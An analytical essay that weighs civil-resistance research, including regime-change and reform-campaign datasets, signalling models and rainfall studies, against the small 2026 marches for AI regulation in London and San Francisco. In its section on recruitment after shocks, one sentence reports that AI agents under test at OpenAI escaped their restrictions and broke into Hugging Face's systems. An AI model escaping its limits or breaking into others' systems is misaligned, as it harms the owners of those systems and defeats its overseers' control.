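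Campaigners who refuse to apply any of the research on regime change still have to choose a strategy. Zivich and colleagues observe that for the clinic's women, "avoidance of a decision is still a decision". A campaigner who plans by instinct, or copies a recent movement seen on television, is also generalising from other cases, and from fewer of them. When Extinction Rebellion began, the large comparative datasets contained little about policy campaigns, so it was reasonable to start by borrowing from the nearest field.

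How far the argument applies depends on the decision. Choosing peaceful over violent methods doesn't require strong evidence, because even if the two were equally effective, as Dworschak's reading allows, that wouldn't justify killing people. The research on regimes offers almost no guidance on whether to organize a mass march or spend a year working on committee hearings, because it didn't study committee work. The argument from shared mechanisms supports the belief that participation helps, but it doesn't support the 3.5% figure, which reflects how much pressure a particular set of governments could withstand.

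In one version of their analysis, Zivich and colleagues assume that the result for women is probably close to the result for men but might be much higher or lower, and they widen the range of their final estimate to reflect that uncertainty. They also suggest building the estimate from smaller steps, such as the chance that a patient reads the text message and the chance that someone who reads it orders the kit. For a campaign for an AI law, the steps include how far a march of a given size moves public opinion, how far public opinion moves legislators, and how many votes the bill is short. Researchers can study each of these under elected governments, without data from regime-change campaigns such as those in Belgrade and Manila.

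## What datasets of reform campaigns show

In 2016, Chenoweth said that nobody yet knew how often reform campaigns succeed, and researchers were still working out how to collect the data. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) introduces a dataset that covers both reform and regime-change campaigns. It lists 2,734 episodes worldwide from 1955 to 2018, more than eight times the 323 campaigns in the first version of NAVCO. Chenoweth and Kang point out that most mass movements seek economic, political, environmental or social reforms, so research on civil resistance has concentrated on the less common kind, regime-change campaigns.

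MEC includes episodes that lasted over a week and involved at least a thousand participants. Chenoweth and Kang tried to capture every such episode reported in English-language sources. They recorded each episode's goals, size, duration and outcome, and whether repression or defections occurred. The categories are comparable to NAVCO's, so researchers can compare a campaign over pensions with a campaign against a president.

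MEC therefore supplies the type of case that NAVCO lacked. A researcher could, for example, take episodes of similar size under elected governments and check whether reform campaigns that produced defections won more often than those that did not. The article's abstract gives no success rates by goal or by method. Violent and nonviolent reform campaigns in democracies would be hard to compare, because the violent group would probably be small and would contain more riots than insurgencies, so "violent" would mean something different from what it means in NAVCO.

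### What the entry rule leaves out

A one-day march does not qualify for MEC on its own, however large it is. Lobbying, litigation and expert work on a draft bill do not qualify either, because they never bring a thousand people together. Many laws come about in these ways. Even if MEC showed that 30% of reform episodes succeeded, an organiser could not tell from it whether spending the same money on lawyers would have worked better, because it leaves out campaigns that relied only on litigation.

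Like NAVCO, MEC misses campaigns that failed while they were still small. The reliance on English-language reports probably makes this worse, because foreign correspondents are more likely to write about a protest that shut down a capital than about one that faded in a provincial town.

MEC ends in 2018, before the AI protests began, but its entry rule still gives a rough idea of whether its results could apply to them. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a protest outside a technology conference in September 2026. In London, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta in February, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Attendance at Pause AI's London march on 21 November was in the hundreds according to the same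 report, and roughly 1,000 according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026).

Two weeks later a different group, Pull the Plug, held a "March Against the Machines" in London. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of people took part. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that more than 30 organisations joined, including Extinction Rebellion, and that the organisers called the march one of the largest anti-AI demonstrations ever held.

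Each of these marches lasted a day, so none would qualify alone. A coder could combine the November and December marches into one British campaign for AI regulation, which would have lasted two weeks and passed a thousand participants if mostly different people came each time. But the demands differ. Pause AI wants a moratorium, whereas Pull the Plug wants what its spokesperson calls "people-led regulation", and its marchers included residents from several parts of the country who oppose data centres. The British protests fall short of MEC's threshold on a strict reading and would be among its smallest cases on a generous one, so results that depend on crowds of hundreds of thousands would be a poor guide to them.

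### Gamson's 53 American groups

Sociologists compared reform groups long before MEC. The best-known study is William Gamson's book *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which covers 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. They ranged from cyclists who wanted better roads to the pro-Nazi German-American Bund. Gamson looked for groups that were trying to mobilise unorganised people against an opponent outside their own ranks. He did not require large crowds, so the sample includes groups that MEC would miss.

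Gamson measured success in two ways, and some groups succeeded by one measure but not the other. A group won *acceptance* if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. It won *new advantages* if those people got at least some of what the group had asked for.

| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Won acceptance | 20 groups | 5 groups |
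| Did not win acceptance | 6 groups | 22 groups |

The success rate was 49% if success means winning new advantages, 47% if it means gaining acceptance, and 38% if it requires both. Five groups gained acceptance but won no new advantages, which Gamson called co-optation. An AI campaign would be in the same position if its leaders joined a government advisory board while companies went on training models as before. Another six groups won new advantages from opponents who never recognised them.

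Groups that wanted to displace their opponent, meaning to remove it from its position or destroy it, were much less likely to win new advantages. Only one of these 16 groups did, compared with 25 of the other 37. Displacement resembles a maximalist goal, although the opponent could be something other than a government. The AI campaigns all count as reformist, but some are closer to displacement than others. A licensing law would leave AI companies in business under supervision. A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence is arguably close to displacement, because it would end the main project of a company such as OpenAI, which was founded to build that technology. If Gamson's pattern still holds, the ban should be much harder to win than a licensing law.

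His most quoted finding is about violence, and it seems to contradict Chenoweth and Stephan. Of the eight groups that used violence, six (75%) won new advantages. None of the seven groups that suffered violence without fighting back won any. Of the 38 groups that had no part in violence, 20 (53%) won new advantages.

The figures are weak evidence that violence helped, because only eight groups were in the violent category. If violence had made no difference, chance alone would have produced at least six successes among those eight about 22% of the time, given the combined success rate of the violent and uninvolved groups. If two of the six successful violent groups had failed, the violent groups' success rate would have been 50%, below that of the uninvolved groups. Gamson did not conclude that violence caused the victories. He thought groups turned to it when they were confident and already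 gaining ground, so it could be a symptom of success as much as a cause. Violence was also seldom their main method and usually accompanied others, such as strikes.

Gamson's results contradict NAVCO less than they appear to, because his violent groups were mostly not armed movements trying to defeat an army. A union whose members fought strikebreakers has little in common with a guerrilla force. All seven groups that suffered violence lost, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of backfire, in which attacks on peaceful protesters win them support. Seven groups are too few to refute that idea, and opponents may have chosen to attack groups that were already weak. But the seven were reformers and radicals in an electoral democracy, which is closer to the situation of AI campaigners than Dili in 1991 was.

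Several researchers reanalysed Gamson's data, which he had published with the book. Homer Steedly and John Foley (1979) used statistical methods that could weigh several characteristics at once. They found that the best predictor of a group's success was that it did not seek to displace its opponents, followed by having more allies and avoiding internal splits. A willingness to use sanctions against opponents also helped, but less. R. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof (1992) reached similar conclusions about displacement goals and internal splits.

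Jack Goldstone (1980) disagreed more sharply. He excluded groups that wanted to displace their opponents and argued that, for the rest, organisation and tactics did little to explain who succeeded, and that the timing of success depended more on national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson disputed this, and 53 groups over 145 years are too few to settle the matter. If Goldstone was right, a group that happens to be ready when a crisis comes may get credit for tactics that made little difference. The reanalyses agree that the goal matters more than the method.

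### How much movements change legislation

A group can win something for its members without changing a law. Researchers who study legislation examine whether a policy would have been different without the movement, usually by tracking protest, public opinion and policy in one country over many years.

Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed articles from leading sociology and political science journals that tested whether parties, interest groups and social movement organisations affected policy. They found an effect in no more than about half of the tests. The share for an average movement is probably lower, because researchers tend to study well-known movements and journals are more likely to publish positive results. A statistically significant effect can also be tiny.

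Edwin Amenta and colleagues (2010) reached a more favourable conclusion in a review of movements in democracies. They reported that most studies show the largest movements had political influence, but that the research had not established how much they mattered. Both reviews can be right, since Amenta and colleagues described the largest movements, while Burstein and Linton counted tests of many kinds of political organisation. The record of the largest movements is less relevant to a new movement than Burstein and Linton's broader count.

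Marco Giugni's *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) helps to explain why the results vary. Giugni compared ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland over about two decades. Protest by itself had little effect on policy, but it had more when the movement also had allies in government and public opinion on its side. Peace movements, which challenged governments over national security, achieved less than ecology movements. That is discouraging for campaigners who want to restrain frontier AI, because the American and Chinese governments treat it as a strategic technology.

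Controlling for public opinion raises the same problem as controlling for crowd size in NAVCO, because it excludes any effect a march had by changing people's minds. But if opinion was shifting anyway and brought people into the street, a model that omits opinion will overstate the march's effect. Researchers can't estimate that effect reliably without knowing whether the march or the shift in opinion came first, and annual data often can't show the order.

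### Why a partial win is hard to code

Judgments about whether a campaign succeeded can change, as they did for the Australian campaign against the Carmichael coal mine. The Adani company planned the mine in central Queensland, and hundreds of activist groups tried to stop it under the name Stop Adani. Robyn Gulliver, Kelly Fielding and Winnifred Louis judged the campaign a success in their monograph *Civil Resistance against Climate Change*. Hundreds of financial institutions and contractors had refused to work on the mine, which was years late and much smaller than planned. In late 2021, after a five-year blockade, Adani announced its first shipment of coal. Gulliver, Fielding and Louis (2022) then asked whether the campaign had failed.

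Both verdicts are defensible. The campaign failed to achieve the goal it was named for, since the mine opened. But a smaller mine that opens late produces less coal, at least for a time, and the banks' refusals may make the next mine harder to finance. The verdict depends on whether a coder compares the result with the campaign's demand or with what would have happened without the protests. Only the second comparison measures what the protesters achieved, whereas NAVCO and MEC record outcomes.

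Gulliver and colleagues report that most of the climate campaigns they studied, like Stop Adani, did not achieve their goals, although many won smaller things along the way. Some of those wins were less than they appeared, because numerous organisations said they would sell their fossil fuel investments but only some did. Counting announcements would therefore give a higher success rate than counting sales.

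In almost half of the civil resistance events examined, the organisers did not make clear whom they were targeting or what they wanted the target to do, so researchers cannot code these events as successes or failures. Dropping them would bias the results if, as seems likely, organisers with clear demands are also better at organising.

Even a lasting local victory may not change national policy. When a bank stops funding a mine, the law stays the same, and another lender may step in. Gulliver and colleagues say that researchers still need data linking civil resistance to reductions in emissions. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a campaign changed which models companies trained or released. If a residents' group stops one data centre but the developer builds in the next county, the campaign has succeeded without preventing the models from being trained.

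Laws are also hard to code, because governments can weaken or repeal them. Australia's carbon price took effect in July 2012, and a new government abolished it in July 2014. A coder would have recorded a success in 2013 but a reversal in 2015. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm from their largest models. A year later he signed a narrower law, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A supporter of the first bill could reasonably call the second a partial success, a defeat or a first step.

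Rival causes also make a campaign's effect hard to identify. ETV Bharat reports that the December march in Britain took place after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for urgent AI regulation in response to an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If Parliament passed an AI law in 2027, a dataset that records a campaign, its demand and the outcome would show marches in November and December and a law the following year, which would look like a success. But the cyberattack might have produced the same law without any marches, or the marches might have made it stronger. The fall of a dictator can have rival causes too, but a movement with two million people in the streets is at least an obvious candidate. The effect of a few hundred marchers in London is harder to separate from that of the attack, newspapers and lobbyists.

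A campaign's different goals can also be confused with one another. In May 2011, while the Greek parliament was debating a new round of austerity, a call on Facebook for demonstrations in Athens and Thessaloniki drew at least 20,000 people by the next day, according to *Contentious Episodes in the Age of Austerity*, a study of such conflicts in Europe by Kriesi, Hutter and colleagues. The protests spread to almost all the major cities, but parliament passed the plan at the end of June. The prime minister, George Papandreou, resigned that November, and the next government continued with austerity. The protesters got what they wanted within six months if their goal was to remove Papandreou, but failed if it was to stop the cuts.

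### What happens after a concession

Goals can also change during a campaign. Sooyeon Kang, the co-author of MEC, studies how protesters who begin by asking for a policy change come to demand that the leader leave office, which Kang calls *demand escalation*. Kang (2021) lists examples from Algeria, Chile, Ecuador, Hong Kong, France, Haiti, Nicaragua and Sudan.

In Nicaragua, protests against welfare reforms began in April 2018. The government cancelled the reforms within days, but its forces had already shot at largely peaceful crowds. The protests grew into the largest mobilisation that President Daniel Ortega had faced. In Hong Kong in 2019, hundreds of thousands of people marched against a bill to allow the extradition of criminal suspects to mainland China. The police tear-gassed and beat protesters, and the government called them rioters. The protests continued after the government's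 leader, Carrie Lam, formally withdrew the bill, and some protesters now wanted her resignation or greater democracy.

Kang argues that state violence gives protesters a new grievance and destroys their remaining trust in the government, so a concession on the original issue comes too late. Kang tested this on a global dataset of reformist and maximalist campaigns and found that demands were more likely to escalate after a disproportionate use of force, according to the abstract in the Mershon Center's *Sooyeon Kang published in Journal of Peace Research* (2023). Demands can also escalate for other reasons. In a doctoral dissertation that compared 78 reformist campaigns and examined three Hong Kong movements in depth, Kang (2021) concluded that several combinations of circumstances can lead to escalation, and that some movements escalate as a deliberate strategy.

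This makes success rates hard to compare. The Hong Kong movement succeeded as a reformist campaign because it got the bill withdrawn, which was all it had first asked for, but it failed as a campaign for democracy. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that allows mainland courts to try some Hong Kong cases, which was close to what the marchers had feared from the bill.

Escalation also distorts average success rates if a dataset codes each campaign only by its final goal. Suppose that 40 of 100 reform campaigns win and 60 lose, and that in 20 of the losing campaigns the police attack the protesters, who then demand that the president resign. Coding those 20 as maximalist leaves 80 reform campaigns with 40 wins, so the reform success rate rises from 40% to 50% although no campaign did any better. The 20 also raise or lower the maximalist success rate, depending on how many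 of the presidents lose power. Fewer campaigns would escalate this way under elected governments that rarely shoot at crowds, so the coding rule would distort the figures for dictatorships more than for democracies.

Even where a concession does end a protest, the government may not carry it out. In *Concessions and Protest Demobilization*, De Vogel and Sun try to explain why autocrats' promises get protesters to go home, even though autocrats often break them afterward. Their formal model has two groups of protesters. Moderates value the promise itself as a symbolic victory, while radicals value only reforms that the ruler has carried out. Neither group can sustain the protest alone, so when a promise satisfies the moderates, the radicals are too few to continue, even if they correctly expect the ruler to break it.

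The model is about autocracies, and broken promises do more damage to elected governments, since opposition parties and newspapers can remind voters of them. But the split between the two groups does not depend on the type of government. A coalition like the one behind the March Against the Machines includes people who would be pleased by the announcement of an AI bill and people who would accept nothing less than a halt to new data centres. A minister could halve turnout at the next march by announcing a consultation, and a dataset that coded outcomes in the week of the announcement would record the consultation as a concession.

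## Crowd size and elected governments

If a minister announces a consultation and this halves the turnout at the next march, the minister gains something only if turnout matters. An autocrat fears a large crowd because it can stop the state working and because it shows that people have lost their fear. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, although the police had beaten and arrested earlier marchers and armed units stood ready in the city. The units held back, and people who heard about this learned that marching was safer than they had thought. Two weeks later the crowd was several times as large, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

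A legal march in a democracy poses neither threat. Police close a few streets on a Saturday, offices reopen on Monday, and attending takes little courage. An elected government can also point out that more people voted for it than marched. A crowd of 3.5% of the British population would be about 2.4 million people, while 9.7 million voted Labour at the 2024 general election.

Crowds affect elected governments less directly. They can warn politicians that votes are at risk, turn worried people into activists, and get a neglected subject into the news and onto parliament's agenda. Larger crowds probably help with each of these, but none of these effects is a reason to expect a government to yield when 3.5% of the population, or any other fixed share, takes part.

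### What a march tells a legislator

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) worked out when a politician should take notice of a protest. In the model, a leader can keep or change a policy but doesn't know how much harm it is doing. Each citizen knows a little about that harm from experience, and marching takes time and effort.

Some extremists march whatever their own experience has been, because they want to push the leader into changing the policy. Other extremists stay at home and hope that the leader will decide in ignorance. Moderates who barely care about the outcome also stay at home. The remaining moderates, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, care about the outcome but have no fixed view, and they march only if what they have seen persuades them that the policy is bad. The leader learns only from their attendance. The leader therefore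 estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes the policy if the remainder exceeds a critical number.

Suppose an MP believes that 1,000 people in the city will march against almost any new technology, and the MP would switch sides on an AI bill if at least 2,000 others joined them. A march of 1,100 would include only about 100 others, which is too few to change the MP's position, while a march of 4,000 would include 3,000 people who normally stay at home, which is enough. The MP would learn nothing from a march by the 1,000 regulars alone, having already expected them to turn out.

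The signal is credible because attending takes time and effort. Signing an online petition takes ten seconds, so a million signatures may come mostly from people who will have forgotten the subject by the next election. The MP's subtraction can also hurt a campaign. If the MP expected 2,000 people and 1,100 came, the MP should conclude that fewer moderates are worried than expected.

A careful legislator also allows for people who are content with the present rules. They have little reason to march, so the absence of marches through London in favour of AI companies doesn't show that they agree with the protesters. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) extended the theory to issues with activists on both sides and reported evidence for it from American demonstrations over the 1991 Gulf War.

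Opinion polls weaken the theory, since a legislator can now easily find out what moderates think. But people tell pollsters they favour many policies that will never affect how they vote. A march gives some idea of how many people care enough to act, which is harder to learn from a poll.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how politicians respond to protest. They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited so that the crowd's size, unity, apparent respectability and apparent commitment varied from one politician to another. The politicians then rated the importance of the issue, stated their position and said what they intended to do about it. Size and unity had the clearest effects, and they influenced politicians whatever their previous views.

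Because Wouters and Walgrave randomly assigned the versions, the differences are unlikely to reflect the politicians' existing opinions. But the politicians answered minutes after the broadcast, and they can state an intention without having to act on it. The weaker effect of commitment also fits Lohmann's theory rather badly, since a protest ought to be more convincing when it demands more of its participants. Politicians may simply respond to the number of protesters.

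### When more people turn up

Places with large protests often change their politics afterwards, but they may have been changing anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?*, by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, uses rainfall to separate the effect of protests from changes already under way. It studies the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, which held coordinated rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax. Rain that day kept some people at home without changing what they believed. If dry places later moved further towards the Republicans than otherwise similar rainy places, the rallies were probably the reason.

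Good weather brought larger crowds to Tea Party rallies and, later, a stronger local movement. Madestam and colleagues measured the movement's strength by donations, media coverage and social network activity, among other things. Support for Tea Party positions rose, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote. Stan Veuger, one of the study's four economists, later put the total at three to six million extra votes in House races, from rallies that drew fewer than a million people. Incumbent members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

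Signalling can't explain all of this, because rain changes how many people attend a rally but not how many agree with it. Rallies that only revealed existing opinion should therefore have had no effect on the vote 18 months later. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed people's political views. The rallies most likely did so through recruitment, with people who met at a rally forming a local group that spent the next year and a half persuading its neighbours.

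The method depends on rain affecting votes only through the rallies. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2024) lists 194 variables that earlier studies had linked to the weather, and rain might also have affected votes through any of them. Most of these alternatives look unlikely for the Tea Party, because it's hard to see how one wet afternoon's effect on people's mood or a shop's takings would alter an election in November of the following year. A more serious worry is that neighbouring counties share the same weather, so data from hundreds of counties may reflect only a handful of separate storms. One of those storms could by chance have passed over a region that was moving away from the Republicans.

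In *Weather to Protest* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios used rainfall in the same way to study the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. They estimated that protest by an extra 1% of a county's population raised the Democratic share of its presidential vote by 5.6 percentage points. That can't hold at every scale. Polls suggest that 4.5% to 8% of Americans took part that summer, so the estimate would imply a national swing of 25 to 45 points, and nothing close to that happened. The estimate may hold only for small differences between counties, or the local counts may have missed many protesters.

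In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to the environment, which avoided the usual bias towards famous movements. They compared opinion before and after each wave of protest, and between places with more and less protest. The protests set off a great deal of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd measurably shifted attitudes and votes. The estimated effects of the other 13 were close to zero and fairly precise.

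A large march for an AI campaign will therefore probably move public opinion very little, unless the campaign has some advantage that most recent movements lacked. The Tea Party worked inside a major party, so legislators could see exactly who would gain if they ignored it. PauseAI UK is strictly non-partisan, which may help it win allies in every party but makes the threat to any particular MP less clear. Britain also need not hold another general election until August 2029.

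### The 3.5% figure and policy demands

Several large protests about policy came near 3.5% of the population, or passed it on some counts.

| Protest | Turnout | Share of population | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, New York, 12 June 1982 | Up to 1 million | 0.4% | A halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons by both superpowers | The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, and the Senate rejected it |
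| Iraq war, London, 15 February 2003 | 750,000 (police) to 2 million (organisers) | 1.3% to 3.4% | Keep Britain out of the invasion | The Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149 |
| Iraq war, Rome, 15 February 2003 | 650,000 (police) to 3 million (organisers) | 1.1% to 5.2% | No Italian support for the war | The government backed the invasion and sent troops after it |
| Climate strike, New Zealand, 27 September 2019 | 170,000 | 3.5% | A strong climate law, a declared emergency and an end to fossil fuel extraction | Parliament passed the Zero Carbon Act in November |
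| Black Lives Matter, United States, summer 2020 | 500,000 on the peak day, 15 to 26 million in all | 0.15%, or 4.5% to 8% | Police accountability, and for some a smaller police budget | A federal bill died in the Senate, and more than 30 states passed police laws |

Whether two of these protests reached the threshold depends on how participants are counted. The organisers' figure for Rome is well above 3.5%, but the police figure is less than a third as large. The Black Lives Matter protests easily pass the threshold if everyone who took part over the summer is counted, but fall far short under Chenoweth's definition, which counts only the largest single event. A campaigner who wanted the rule to hold could therefore say that either protest fell short, while an opponent of the rule could say that it passed the threshold and still failed.

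New Zealand is the clearest case of a policy protest that reached 3.5% in one day, but it supports the rule less than it first appears to. Parliament passed the climate law by 119 votes to 1 six weeks after the strike, but the government had introduced the bill in May, four months before the strike, and the governing parties already had the votes to pass it. The strike may have helped keep the main opposition party's support for the law, which would matter because a law backed by both sides is harder to repeal. The strikers did not get an end to fossil fuel extraction. Parliament declared a climate emergency in December 2020, after an election, and in October 2025 a later government announced a weaker target for methane.

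The anti-war marchers failed to stop the invasion of Iraq, which began 33 days after the London march. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had publicly committed himself to the American position. The Conservative opposition also supported the war, so Blair could win the vote in parliament even if a large share of Labour MPs voted against him. Even if two million people marched, as the organisers claimed, they had no way to make the MPs who supported the war change their votes within a month.

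Supporters of the nuclear freeze campaign think it had more influence than its failed resolution suggests. In 1982, voters approved the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it, and by early 1984 President Ronald Reagan was speaking more warmly about talks with the Soviet Union. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. But the change of leadership in Moscow could explain that treaty without the Central Park rally, and the treaty eliminated existing weapons, whereas the campaign had asked for a halt to new ones.

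Campaigns also win with far fewer people. The French Yellow Vests began in November 2018 as a protest against higher fuel taxes. The interior ministry counted fewer than 300,000 people on the first day, or 0.4% of the population, and the government dropped the tax rise within three weeks. Crowd size was only part of the pressure, because the Yellow Vests also blocked roads and some of them rioted. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* that a movement of this size needs both moderates and radicals, and that moderates leave once radicals turn violent. The movement would then first lose the people whose attendance politicians would learn the most from, according to Lohmann's model.

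Five protests are too few to estimate how often a crowd of any size wins, but if the organisers' count for Rome is anywhere near right, they show that a turnout of 3.5% of the population doesn't guarantee a policy victory. Turnout seems to explain these outcomes less well than what the government had already decided and whether it needed the marchers' votes.

### How large the AI protests are

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, and in the United Kingdom it is about 2.4 million. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march in London that PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest to focus specifically on AI. The usual count of about 300 people is for the march's peak. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, at 500.

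Reports of attendance at PauseAI UK's march on 21 November range from hundreds to about 1,000. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the higher figure and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest so far. The March Against the Machines on 5 December drew hundreds more. Even at 1,000, the largest of the three London marches would have to be 2,400 times as large to reach 3.5% of the UK population.

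American turnout is even lower relative to population. Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race, reported nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco in March and drew about 400 on 11 July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure for July, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, while Hunter's local report, *Photos* (2026), puts it in the hundreds. The group marched again in September, when about 43,000 people were in the city for a technology conference. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens of protesters, and Torrez reported about two dozen.

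The most widespread American AI protest so far was a walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable, an organisation whose founders include climate activists and union leaders, arranged rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses to demand federal legislation. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported that about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office. Fifty rallies of that size would have drawn about 1,200 people in total, and 12 million is 10,000 times that.

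Even the biggest recent marches on other subjects drew less than 3.5% of the population. In March 2026 a coalition of anti-racist and anti-war groups marched through London. The organisers claimed half a million people and the police estimated more than 50,000, according to Dnews' *Λονδίνο*. The higher figure is 0.7% of the British population. The "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump in October 2025 drew nearly seven million people across the United States by the organisers' count, or about 2% of the population.

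In Lohmann's model, who attends a protest matters more than what share of the population attends. The February march drew some people who don't usually protest about AI. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors who feared for their work, and found that several marchers hadn't followed the week's main AI news. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that a large fraction of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before. An MP who knew this should discount the size of the crowd less.

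MPs could more easily discount much of the December crowd. LaPresse reported that Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK were among the groups that joined the march, and an MP might assume that their members would march for many causes. The protesters' concerns ranged from copyright and lost jobs to data centres' electricity use. A coalition brings in more people but may look less united, and unity was one of the two features that influenced the Belgian politicians.

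### Whether small protests prepare for large ones

PauseAI UK's strategy doesn't depend on its present numbers. Miller reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and expects more people to join as advances in AI frighten them. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to about 730 by 21 November, which is within the range of the reports, and would reach 2.4 million after 13 doublings, in about autumn 2033. Miller cautions that the seven-month figure is not exact and that turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising. A protest in February 2025 was smaller than the trend because Miller was busy with other things.

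In the group's more hopeful scenario, an AI disaster that is serious but not catastrophic for humanity suddenly alarms millions of people. PauseAI UK calls a march, a million people come, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. A million people would be 1.4% of the UK population, so the movement's own scenario for success does not depend on the 3.5% rule.

A commenter on Miller's post calculated that steady doubling would produce a march of only about 10,000 by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd by 100. The commenter gave the doubling a 50% chance of continuing, the disaster 10% and a sufficient government response 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster at about 30%. If the government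 then had an even chance of responding sufficiently, the combined chance would be 7.5%. All these figures are guesses, but the combined chance is fifteen times higher, largely because of the higher estimate for a government response after a disaster.

Events in 2026 give some evidence that people join campaigns after shocks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. At most about 1,000 people attended the November march in London, which came after both events. Signing up is easy, and many people who do so in an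 alarming week never attend an event.

An existing movement can make a difference at such moments. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany's long-established anti-nuclear groups quickly organised mass protests, while people in many other countries saw the same news and did little. But large protests don't always need years of small ones. In January 2012 millions of Americans objected to the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, within weeks of first hearing about it, and Congress shelved it. Large websites, including Wikipedia, had told their users about the bill by going dark for a day. AI campaigners can hardly expect such help from technology companies.

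Small marches may also put off people a movement needs later. *Group size and protest mobilization across movements and countermovements* describes experiments in Germany in which activists received high or low turnout forecasts before a real demonstration. Left-wing activists were 5.8% more likely to take part when they expected a large crowd, according to a summary on ResponseSource. If AI protesters respond similarly, a series of small marches could keep the next one small. An MP who sees two dozen people outside a conference of 43,000 may also reasonably conclude that few voters care.

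None of this is a strong argument against keeping an organisation going. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and early in 2026 it had perhaps 100 volunteers who would reliably turn up when asked. Training more volunteers, and keeping the contact details of everyone who signs up in a frightening week, would prepare it for a shock at little risk. Marches are riskier because everyone can see if few people come. PauseAI UK has begun to reduce that risk by holding marches alongside conferences, where it can recruit marchers from the audience beforehand.

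## Defection and economic pressure

A few hundred researchers who refused to work could stall an AI company's most important projects, whereas a government can easily ignore a march of that size. Defection might therefore suit a small movement better than mass marches, if the movement can win over people AI companies need as badly as dictators need soldiers.

### Whose refusal brings down a ruler

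Rulers depend on soldiers, police, civil servants, judges and the workers who keep the country running. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that these people can more easily abandon a government whose opponents are unarmed. Soldiers under attack have good reason to stay with their unit, and guerrillas may torture or kill those who surrender. An unarmed crowd poses neither danger, and soldiers who shoot at it may later face consequences.

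Stephan and Chenoweth found that, across 94 nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were 46 times as high for those that produced large-scale defections by security forces as for those that didn't. Across 173 violent campaigns, defections made no significant difference. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if nonviolent campaigns without defections succeeded once for every two failures, those with defections would succeed 23 times for every failure, and the success rate would rise from 33% to 96%. Their later book puts the increase in the probability of success at 60%, which is close to the 63-point rise in this example if it means percentage points.

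Neither figure shows that defections caused the victories. The data record whether the security forces broke down during a campaign but not when, and soldiers also desert rulers who are already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design can't establish causation.

Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant link between nonviolence and defection. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) divided disloyalty into types and found that the method of resistance affects which type occurs. Nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to criticise the regime openly, withdraw their support or shirk, as the Serbian police did when they ignored the order to fire in 2000. Security forces are more likely to desert or switch sides in violent campaigns.

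Isolated refusals to obey seldom bring down a ruler. Neu (2018), writing for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, concludes that overthrowing a dictator takes large-scale shifts in loyalty, probably including top officers. Rulers can make such shifts less likely by dividing their forces into specialised units. Peace Science Digest reports research in which the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% when forces were minimally divided and 14% when they were moderately divided.

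### Who could stop an AI company

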